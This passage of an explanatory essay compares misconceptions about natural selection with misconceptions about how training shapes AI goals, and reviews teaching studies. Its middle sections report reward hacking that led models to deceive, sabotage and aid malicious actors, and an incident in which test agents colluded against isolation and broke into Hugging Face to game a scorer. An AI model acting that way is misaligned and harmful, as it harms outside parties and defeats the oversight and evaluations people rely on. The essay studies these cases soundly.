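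A later clarification of the model compares this with human motives. People differ in how much they want status, children or new knowledge. Natural selection favoured all these desires in at least some people when everybody lived in small groups, but today they lead to very different lives. A very curious person may become a researcher, and somebody less cautious than most may start a company or take up a dangerous sport.

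The clarification also names two important causes of motives that the model leaves out. A system might change its aims by reflecting on them, which could matter more than anything in its training. AI systems that remember more and communicate with one another might also pass on aims, as people do through culture. Both processes are currently limited because systems tend to lose track of what they are doing in very long tasks. If systems improve at such tasks, their motives could change after developers have tested and released them.

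Researchers can use the model to form hypotheses. To find out which motive a particular system has, they need to put it in situations where the motives lead to different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right of the level.

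The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than what its reward was for.

A character that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so a count of coins collected can overstate how much a character seeks them. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained character got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline character got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained character was better at staying alive.

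Researchers could easily prevent the mistake once they knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, then avoided it by spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level. Characters trained this way could find a coin anywhere. In the terms of Mallen and Shlegeris's model, running to the right no longer scored as well as going for the coin, so training could select between them.

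In another of Langosco's games, the researchers trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze. The reward favoured colour and shape equally, so the network could have learned to pursue either. The researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Something about the network or the training method made colour easier to learn.

In a third game, the network earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. This closely resembles the human taste for sugar, which evolved when sugar was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful.

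These results support Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal. They are weaker evidence against Christiano, who was writing about systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world. The networks in these games received only pixels as input and had little opportunity to learn that a reward existed. The researchers also had to infer the goals from behaviour. The first CoinRun results fit "run to the right" and "run to the wall at the end" equally well, so the researchers needed further tests to favour "run to the right".

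### Systems that learned to cheat

Language models have far more information about training than a CoinRun character does, because people have written a great deal about it. They also sometimes engage in *reward hacking*, getting a high reward without doing what the developers intended.

The AI company Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in a November 2025 paper. Its researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Models that learned such tricks could go on to deceive people and sabotage work. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also cooperated with malicious actors and hid its intentions, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

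The IBTimes UK headline oversimplifies the model's behaviour. A system that wanted only reward would have no obvious reason to help malicious actors, unless it expected to be rewarded for doing so. The model seems to have learned something broader than a desire for reward, perhaps a general readiness to break rules.

The effect of the instructions supports this reading. According to the title of The Decoder's report, strict prompts against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. Perhaps a model that earns reward for a forbidden trick also learns to disobey, while a model allowed to use the trick does not. If so, two models could perform the same trick for the same reward and develop different motives, as the behavioral selection model would predict. However, the researchers planted the hints, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can have these effects, but not how often it does.

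A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

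Some of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers by the intended method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check.

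This false belief is evidence about the agents' aims. The check didn't exist, so they couldn't have learned about it by being caught. They inferred it from what they had read about the test, then planned around it. Unlike Turner's robot, which has no thoughts about its reward, these agents thought a good deal about how somebody would score them, so "it wants a high score" is a more reasonable description of them than of the CoinRun character.

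This does not show that each agent was a fitness-seeker. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score might do this if it expected to benefit from a shared trick, but the behaviour also fits a kludge that includes a habit of cooperating. A test score also differs from a reward in training. The agents may have learned in training to find out how their work would be marked, and kept doing so where the mark had no effect on them.

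METR could not trace the behaviour to its source, because earlier incidents during training were outside the scope of its investigation. The investigators also had about 1,300 very long records of the agents' actions and reasoning, more than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish, among other things, whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning.

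### How many specialists make the mistake

Turner thought few people had fully absorbed his point. Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger replied that they and their colleagues had already made the point in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which states that nobody knows how to train a system to pursue a specified reward. Hubinger added that most serious alignment researchers now understood this. Ngo also thought Turner had overstated both his conclusion and the number of people who got it wrong.

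Turner answered with examples. He had asked a senior researcher to predict the result of a certain kind of training, and the researcher made the mistake and later acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with him. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, said that he often has to explain the point too. In his experience, people understand it but have not applied it to the rest of their thinking. Although nobody was rushing them, they may be a little like the physical scientists who accepted purpose statements under time pressure.

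In a later comment, Turner described a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Turner understood Bengio to be claiming that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward, and the two disagreed about it afterwards. Another commenter suggested that they had misunderstood each other because Bengio was talking about what training selects for and Turner was talking about the trained system's goals. Turner did not accept this, but only his account of the conversation appears there. He had earlier admitted misreading part of a paper he had cited as an example of the error.

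Forum disputes don't measure how common a belief is among specialists, because commenters choose to take part, the examples come mostly from private conversations, and the words "few" and "most" aren't based on a count. Researchers could test Ngo's prediction that specialists in reinforcement learning would give broadly sensible answers if asked about the policy's target separately from the algorithm's. A survey could also describe how CoinRun characters are trained and ask specialists where a character will go when the coin moves. That question has a known answer, unlike most questions about the goals of future AI.

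*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to measuring what specialists know. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

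| Idea | Field of research | Unfamiliar to |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI pursue what people intend) | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people find hard to check) | AI safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on) | AI safety | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they knew more and thought better) | AI safety | 77% |
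| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |

Field's summary says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That conflicts with the table, in which 37% knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most of these experts knew little about an idea that AI safety researchers treat as basic. But experts who don't know a term may still understand what it names. For example, an engineer who has never heard of goal misgeneralization may have watched a system learn the wrong thing many times.

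The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the statement about tools was 3.5 in industry, 3.1 among academics and 2.6 among safety researchers. Some of those who agreed with it may have made the mistake of dismissal, reasoning that a simple training rule cannot produce a system with aims. Others may just expect developers to prefer building tools.

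Field found that the people who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophic risks, and suggested that better explanations of the basic ideas would help. The figures are consistent with this, but they could also mean that people who are already worried go on to read about safety. Nine in ten of those Field contacted did not respond, and only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. None of the nine statements mentions reward, so two experts who disagreed completely about Turner's robot could have given identical answers.

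## What teaching changes

Field suggested that better explanations of the basic ideas would help experts judge the risks of AI. Ordinary teaching about evolution gives little reason for confidence, since most of the students Nehm and Reilly tested still relied on a misconception after a year of college biology. Researchers have since tried methods aimed at the habits of thought behind such mistakes. Some of these methods produced large gains within an hour, but few researchers checked whether the gains lasted. Studies of teaching about machine training have mostly tested whether learners know how a system learns, not whether they think it has goals.

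### A story about pilosas

American guidelines recommend that schools not teach natural selection in full until students are at least 13. In *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014) suspected that this was too late, because by then children have had years to combine their ideas about purpose and fixed natures into a theory of their own.

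The researchers wrote a ten-page picture book for children aged five to eight about pilosas, invented mammals that catch insects with their trunks. Some pilosas have wide trunks and some have thin ones. When the climate changes, the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels, where wide trunks are little use. Pilosas with thin trunks eat better, live longer and have more young, which inherit their thin trunks. Eventually most pilosas have thin trunks. The researchers avoided suggesting that the animals changed in order to eat.

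A researcher read the book to each of 61 children in Boston, then asked them about pilosas and a different invented animal. To count as understanding selection, a child had to know the basic facts, explain the change by differences in survival, and never suggest that an animal changed during its life. The table shows the share of children who met all three criteria.

| Age | Before the book | Pilosas, same day | New animal, same day | New animal, three months later |
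|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 11% | 54% | 43% | 43% |
| 7–8 | 42% | 90% | 79% | 87% |

The last column covers only the 44 children who came back. Their results suggest that they learned something lasting from the book, although they may have been the children who enjoyed it most.

For a second experiment with 32 children, the researchers rewrote the story so that thin trunks spread gradually over many generations, and added that animals keep the traits they are born with. All 16 of the older children then explained the change in a new animal by survival and reproduction. Among the younger children, 82% understood the change in pilosas and 51% could apply the idea to a new animal. The children in this experiment had more prompts than those in the first, so the results do not show that the revised story was better.

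Neither experiment had a control group. Practice with the questions may have helped, but the children never learned which of their answers were right, so practice alone probably didn't cause such large gains. A more serious limit is that every animal had changed in a trait that helped it get food, so a child could have learned just to retell the story with a longer neck in place of a thinner trunk.

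The first experiments took place in a laboratory, as Emmons, Smith and Kelemen (2016) note in *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*. In *Teaching natural selection in early elementary classrooms*, Brown, Ronfard and Kelemen (2020) asked six Massachusetts teachers to use the book with their own classes. Among 220 second and third graders, the share who could use selection to explain a change in a new animal rose from 2% to 53%, and the share who expressed any misconception fell from 85% to 23%. This study had no control group either, and the children took the last test within two or three days of the first.

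The teachers also ran a simulation in which the children could watch selection happen. Each child received a pilosa with a wide or a thin trunk. In every generation, pilosas with thin trunks had two young, while some with wide trunks had one and others had none. The class did this for three generations and drew a graph of the totals.

Suppose a class starts with 4 thin-trunked animals and 16 wide-trunked ones. In each generation, the thin-trunked animals have two offspring each, half of the wide-trunked animals have one each, and the parents then die. The next three generations have 8 thin and 8 wide, 16 thin and 4 wide, and 32 thin and 2 wide. The share with thin trunks rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and then 94%, although no animal's trunk changes. Students often miss that a population can change this way, even when they know that individuals differ. Every class did the activity, so nobody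 can tell how much it added to the book's effect.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether children who began with purpose explanations learned less than the others. Of the 188 children with a misconception at the start, 61 mentioned a purpose, need or effort, or an agent such as Nature. The rest said only that the animals changed or grew. Both groups learned about equally well, which counts against the idea that purpose explanations are especially hard to overcome. However, the first group knew more biology, averaging 3.2 correct answers to six factual questions against 1.7 for the others, and this may have offset a real disadvantage. Some of the other children may also have assumed a purpose without mentioning it.

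### Challenging purpose explanations directly

Kelemen's group designed the storybook to challenge purpose explanations through the story itself. The second version, for example, stressed that an animal's traits do not change to meet a need. Wingert, Bassett and colleagues (2022) taught students about purpose explanations explicitly in an undergraduate course on evolution and health, described in *The impact of direct challenges to student endorsement of teleological reasoning*. Students learned what teleological reasoning is, picked out faulty purpose statements in weekly quizzes, and corrected them. They also looked for such statements in their reading and in what the professor and other students said.

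The researchers compared this course with a human physiology course by the same professor. Of 83 students, 48 in the evolution course and 26 in the physiology course completed every survey. On a five-point scale, the evolution students' average agreement with unwarranted purpose statements fell from 3 to 2 over the semester, a drop of about 1.2 standard deviations. Their average score on 14 questions about natural selection rose from 9.0 to 10.3, about half a standard deviation. Neither measure changed reliably in the physiology course.

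The comparison cannot show that the direct challenges helped, because the physiology course did not specifically teach evolution, and an ordinary evolution course might have done as well. The students also chose their own courses, and the last survey came in the final week of the semester.

Agreement with purpose statements fell for 96% of the evolution students, but almost a quarter of them did worse on natural selection than at the start. Students can evidently learn to reject the wording of an explanation without learning the correct explanation. That is what one would expect if Kampourakis is right that the wording was not the real mistake.

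Hartelt and Martens (2024), in *Influence of self-assessment and conditional metaconceptual knowledge on students' self-regulation*, tested an approach closer to Kampourakis's on 730 biology students in the upper years of German secondary schools. Some students compared their own explanations with a list of intuitive and scientific ideas, some learned when an intuitive idea is appropriate and when it isn't, and some did both. A comparison group had lessons that did not address their intuitions.

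In *Students' knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution*, Hartelt and Martens use the example of someone walking into the kitchen to get a glass of water to show when it is appropriate to explain something by its purpose. The person's purpose explains the walk, but an elephant's need to reach food does not explain its trunk in the same way.

Hartelt and Martens (2025), in *Promoting Metacognitive Awareness and Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in Evolution Education*, found that students who assessed their own answers used more scientific ideas afterwards. Students who learned when intuitions apply also used fewer intuitive ideas and became better at spotting inappropriate wording. Both groups did better than the control group, which had spent more time on the science. Neither group reported being more aware of their own thinking, so a questionnaire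 about awareness would not have detected the improvement. Hartelt and Martens recommend adding the activities to ordinary lessons.

### Explaining why people make the mistake

Some researchers think people's mistakes come from scattered gaps in their knowledge, while others blame an underlying habit of thought. Correcting the mistakes one at a time should be enough if they come from gaps, but if they come from a habit, learners may need to know about the habit to recognise it in cases their teacher never mentioned.

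Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen, in *Explaining “Why” Matters* (2026), tested this with 127 American elementary school teachers. All the teachers watched an animated version of the storybook. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three versions of the next part of the course:

- The control version briefly repeated the science and mentioned that students often misunderstand it.
- The description version added examples of purpose-based mistakes and explained why each was wrong.
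- The explanation version added the same examples, and also a seven-minute video about why people make such mistakes. It described a bias towards purpose that begins in childhood and makes some wrong explanations feel natural.

All three groups improved about equally on a test that resembled the storybook. Across the groups, the share of teachers who gave a correct explanation rose from 32% to 71%. The researchers also gave teachers a standard multiple-choice test, with questions about finches and lizards, to see whether they could apply what they had learned more widely.

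| Version | Score out of 15 before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Description | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Explanation | 7.9 | 10.7 |

After adjusting for first scores, the researchers found that the explanation group scored about 1.7 points higher than the control group. They describe this as a benefit of explaining why misconceptions arise. But the explanation group did not reliably do better than the description group, which saw the same examples without the explanation. Those two groups differed by about 0.9 points, which could easily happen by chance in a study of this size. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for the examples and explanation together than for the explanation alone.

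The explanation group also spent longer on the course. Elgamal and colleagues reply that extra time should have raised scores on the storybook test too. But that test only sorted teachers into those who understood selection and those who didn't, so it could have missed a modest gain. All the teachers took the final tests immediately after the course.

The table compares the designs of the five studies.

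| Study | People | Comparison | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelemen and colleagues | 61 and 32 children | None | Three months later for 44 children, same day for the rest |
| Brown and colleagues | 220 children | None | Within two or three days |
| Wingert and colleagues | 74 undergraduates | A different course, not randomly assigned | Last week of the semester |
| Hartelt and Martens | 730 secondary students | Lessons that did not address intuitions | A follow-up after the first post-test |
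| Elgamal and colleagues | 127 teachers | Random assignment to three versions | Immediately afterwards |

### Students who train a model themselves

A class can watch a real model being trained, whereas it has to act out natural selection with invented animals. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, built a language model small enough to train in a web browser. (Nicolas Pope is not the Quintin Pope who criticised the evolution analogy.) A student chooses some text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, and starts the training. The loss falls, and within minutes the output changes from random characters to fairly coherent writing.

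Pope and Tedre gave this as homework in a first-year computing course in Finland. 162 students explained, before and after the homework, why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. At first, many thought the model had searched the web badly or had mistranslated English results into Finnish. Mentions of such misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

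Like the storybook studies, this one had no control group and no delayed test. The homework also told students to choose data and watch what happened, which directed them towards the answer that became more common. Many wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. This is a good explanation for mistakes by the models they had just trained, but a worse one for a commercial chatbot that praises a bad business plan, because the chatbot may have had plenty of data but received higher scores for flattery. A failed web search can be the right explanation for a mistake by a chatbot that does search the web.

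The activity still lets students watch sentences emerge from random letters, which few chatbot users see. This gives them a reason to doubt that a programmer wrote the sentences or that the model looked them up. Pope and Tedre did not test whether students had changed their minds about this, or whether they thought a model could have goals.

*ARtonomous* (Dietz, Tarrow and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier activity that used reinforcement learning. In individual 90-minute online sessions, 15 pupils aged 11 to 14 trained a virtual school bus to follow a route. They tested the bus, found a turn it handled badly, and chose a practice track with more turns like it. They also wrote ordinary code to make the bus stop and flash its lights when it picked up passengers.

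Afterwards, 14 of the 15 could say that the system learns from rewards, penalties or experience. All of them suggested a sensible practice track for a robot that failed on a new route. They also judged whether code or reinforcement learning would suit eight other tasks, and averaged 85% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. All had programmed before, and nearly half came through a mailing list for employees of a large technology company, so other pupils might find the activity harder.

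The judgements about code and training bear on the belief that somebody wrote every rule a chatbot follows. A pupil who has written an instruction for flashing the lights, but none for turning left, knows from experience that one machine can have both programmed and trained behaviour. In *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education*, Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 63 works and argued that schools should stop treating rule-based programming as central. That would make sense if programming lessons led pupils to expect rules everywhere, but the results from Dietz and colleagues suggest that programming can help if it is taught alongside training.

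Their pupils may have learned a different mistake, that every trained system wants its reward. Asked for a new example of reinforcement learning, one pupil described a teacher who punishes a student for not doing homework, so that the student does it the next day. The researchers reasonably accepted this as learning from a penalty. But the student knows about the punishment and acts to avoid it, which the school bus need not do. The introduction had compared the bus to a dog in training, and a dog may well want its treat. A lesson with this comparison could teach people how reward works in training and still leave them with that mistake. To find out, a researcher could ask pupils what the bus would do if it could collect its reward without driving the route.

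### Which methods should carry over

The four explanations for why people misunderstand selection suggest different lessons about training. The table pairs methods of teaching evolution with their nearest equivalents for teaching about chatbots.

| Diagnosis | Method for evolution | Version for training |
|---|---|---|
| Need or benefit | Show that a useful variant may never appear | Show that training cannot reward an answer the model never gives |
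| Design stance | Teach when purpose wording is right | Sort a chatbot's habits into those that code produces and those that training favoured |
| Essentialism | Point out how much the pilosas differ | Ask one model the same question many times |
| Kind of process | Act out several generations and graph the totals | Follow a probability through many small updates |

The method for the design stance needs the most change. A student can learn that nobody designed the elephant, but a lesson about chatbots has to describe the designers' role accurately. If a teacher used Elgamal and colleagues' video about the purpose bias unchanged, learners who had just heard that purpose explanations mislead people might reject the true statement that a company wanted its chatbot to be polite.

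Chi's account, that people look for a single directed event, makes the strongest prediction about transfer. If it is right, learners who act out how thin trunks spread among pilosas, fictional animals used to teach natural selection, should then understand machine training better, even if nobody mentions AI. If mistakes about chatbots come from experience with ordinary software, that lesson should make no difference, and one that contrasts code with training should help considerably.

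An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to the pilosa simulation, the school bus activity or an unrelated lesson. Afterwards, everyone would explain how a chatbot became polite and how dye spreads through water. If the pilosa group gave better answers to both questions, that would support Chi. If only the school bus group improved, and only on the chatbot question, teachers could leave evolution out of lessons about AI.

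### A lesson with two actions

A teacher could combine these methods by using the earlier two-action policy. The first action could be a curt answer, which the model gives 90% of the time, and the second a polite one. Raters give polite answers 1 point and curt answers 0.

1. *Ask first.* Learners write down how they think a chatbot becomes polite. The teacher keeps the answers.
2. *Show the variation.* A bag holds nine cards marked "curt" and one marked "polite". Learners take turns to draw a card, record it and put it back. They see that one model can give different answers, and that most trials earn nothing.
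3. *Follow the updates.* With a step size of 1, the average chance of a polite answer goes from 10% to 14% after two updates, 22% after four, 37% after six and 60% after eight. The teacher asks at which update the model became polite. No single update is the right answer.
4. *Separate need from reward.* Users would often be better served by a third kind of answer, a question about what they mean, but this model never asks one. Learners predict what training will do about it. It will do nothing, because there is no such answer to score.
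5. *Change the label.* The teacher crosses out "polite", writes "flattering" and leaves the points alone. All the percentages stay the same, since the update depends only on the score and not on whether the answer is good for anyone.
6. *Look at the product.* Learners decide whether this model wants points. It has only two probabilities, and no way to represent points or plan how to get them. The teacher then describes a robot, trained with rewards, that drives round a fallen chair to reach a bin. Learners suggest how to find out whether the robot is pursuing the bin, for example by moving it.
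7. *Ask again.* Learners answer the first question once more, at the end of the lesson and a few months later.

The third step addresses the search for a leading event, and the fourth addresses explanations by need. The sixth is included because the first five could easily give the impression that nothing a machine does has an aim.

The example could also mislead because it gives politeness its own number, which training can raise without changing anything else. Language models don't work this way, and a teacher who doesn't say so may strengthen the belief that politeness is a removable filter.

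### Overcorrection

A learner who gives up one mistake about purpose may adopt the opposite one. The students in the course Wingert and colleagues studied show two ways this can happen.

Some students became suspicious of correct statements. In a book on the human body, they read that adaptations "evolve to" promote health only insofar as this helps individuals have more surviving offspring. The author was describing selection, but several students mistook this for a faulty claim about purpose, apparently because of the words "evolve to". The professor used the sentence to explain when biologists can properly use such wording.

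Other students explained evolution by chance instead of purpose. One wrote that the hardest part to grasp was that evolution is random. Another called natural selection "a completely random process" and objected that, if it were, the least fit individuals might sometimes survive. The least fit do sometimes survive, but selection is not completely random, because fitter individuals leave more offspring on average. These students had learned that evolution has no plan but overlooked how selection makes it work. Someone could make the same mistake about machine training by concluding that a system with no programmed answers must produce its answers by luck.

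The second student went further and asked why anything people do matters if they are here by chance and their lives have no real purpose. The student found this conclusion unacceptable and decided that teleology was impossible to reject. The argument assumes that a process without a purpose can only produce creatures without purposes. Someone who keeps that assumption must either deny that people have purposes of their own or insist that evolution has a purpose, and both positions are wrong.

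Someone who learns that gradient descent only lowers a number could face the same choice. If they think that goals must come from a process with goals, they may conclude that a chatbot cannot have any, whatever it does. Or they may see a system pursue something persistently and decide that training must have wanted it to. The hawk is the simplest correction to both mistakes, because it has goals even though natural selection has none.

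Lessons meant to make AI less mysterious carry some of this risk. Tedre and colleagues want children to understand that AI is designed technology and is not intelligent in the way people are. Pope and Tedre count it as progress when students stop describing a model as an autonomous agent and start talking about its data. Both aims are sensible for a small model that produces garbled Shakespeare, but they would not prepare anyone for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which reasoned at length about how they would be scored. A student who had learned never to describe a machine as an agent would have trouble saying what those systems did.

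Teaching people when an intuition applies, as Hartelt and Martens did, seems safer than warning them against purpose-based explanations in general. A similar lesson about AI would have to treat the developers, the training and the trained system separately.

Teachers will notice overcorrection only if they test for it. The survey Wingert and colleagues used included five true purpose statements among its controls, but they analysed only the answers to the twenty unwarranted purpose statements. On that measure, a student who rejected every purpose, including the purpose of a hammer, would have earned the best possible score. A test on AI should therefore include some systems that do pursue a goal, such as a chess program, and deduct marks from students who deny that these systems have goals.
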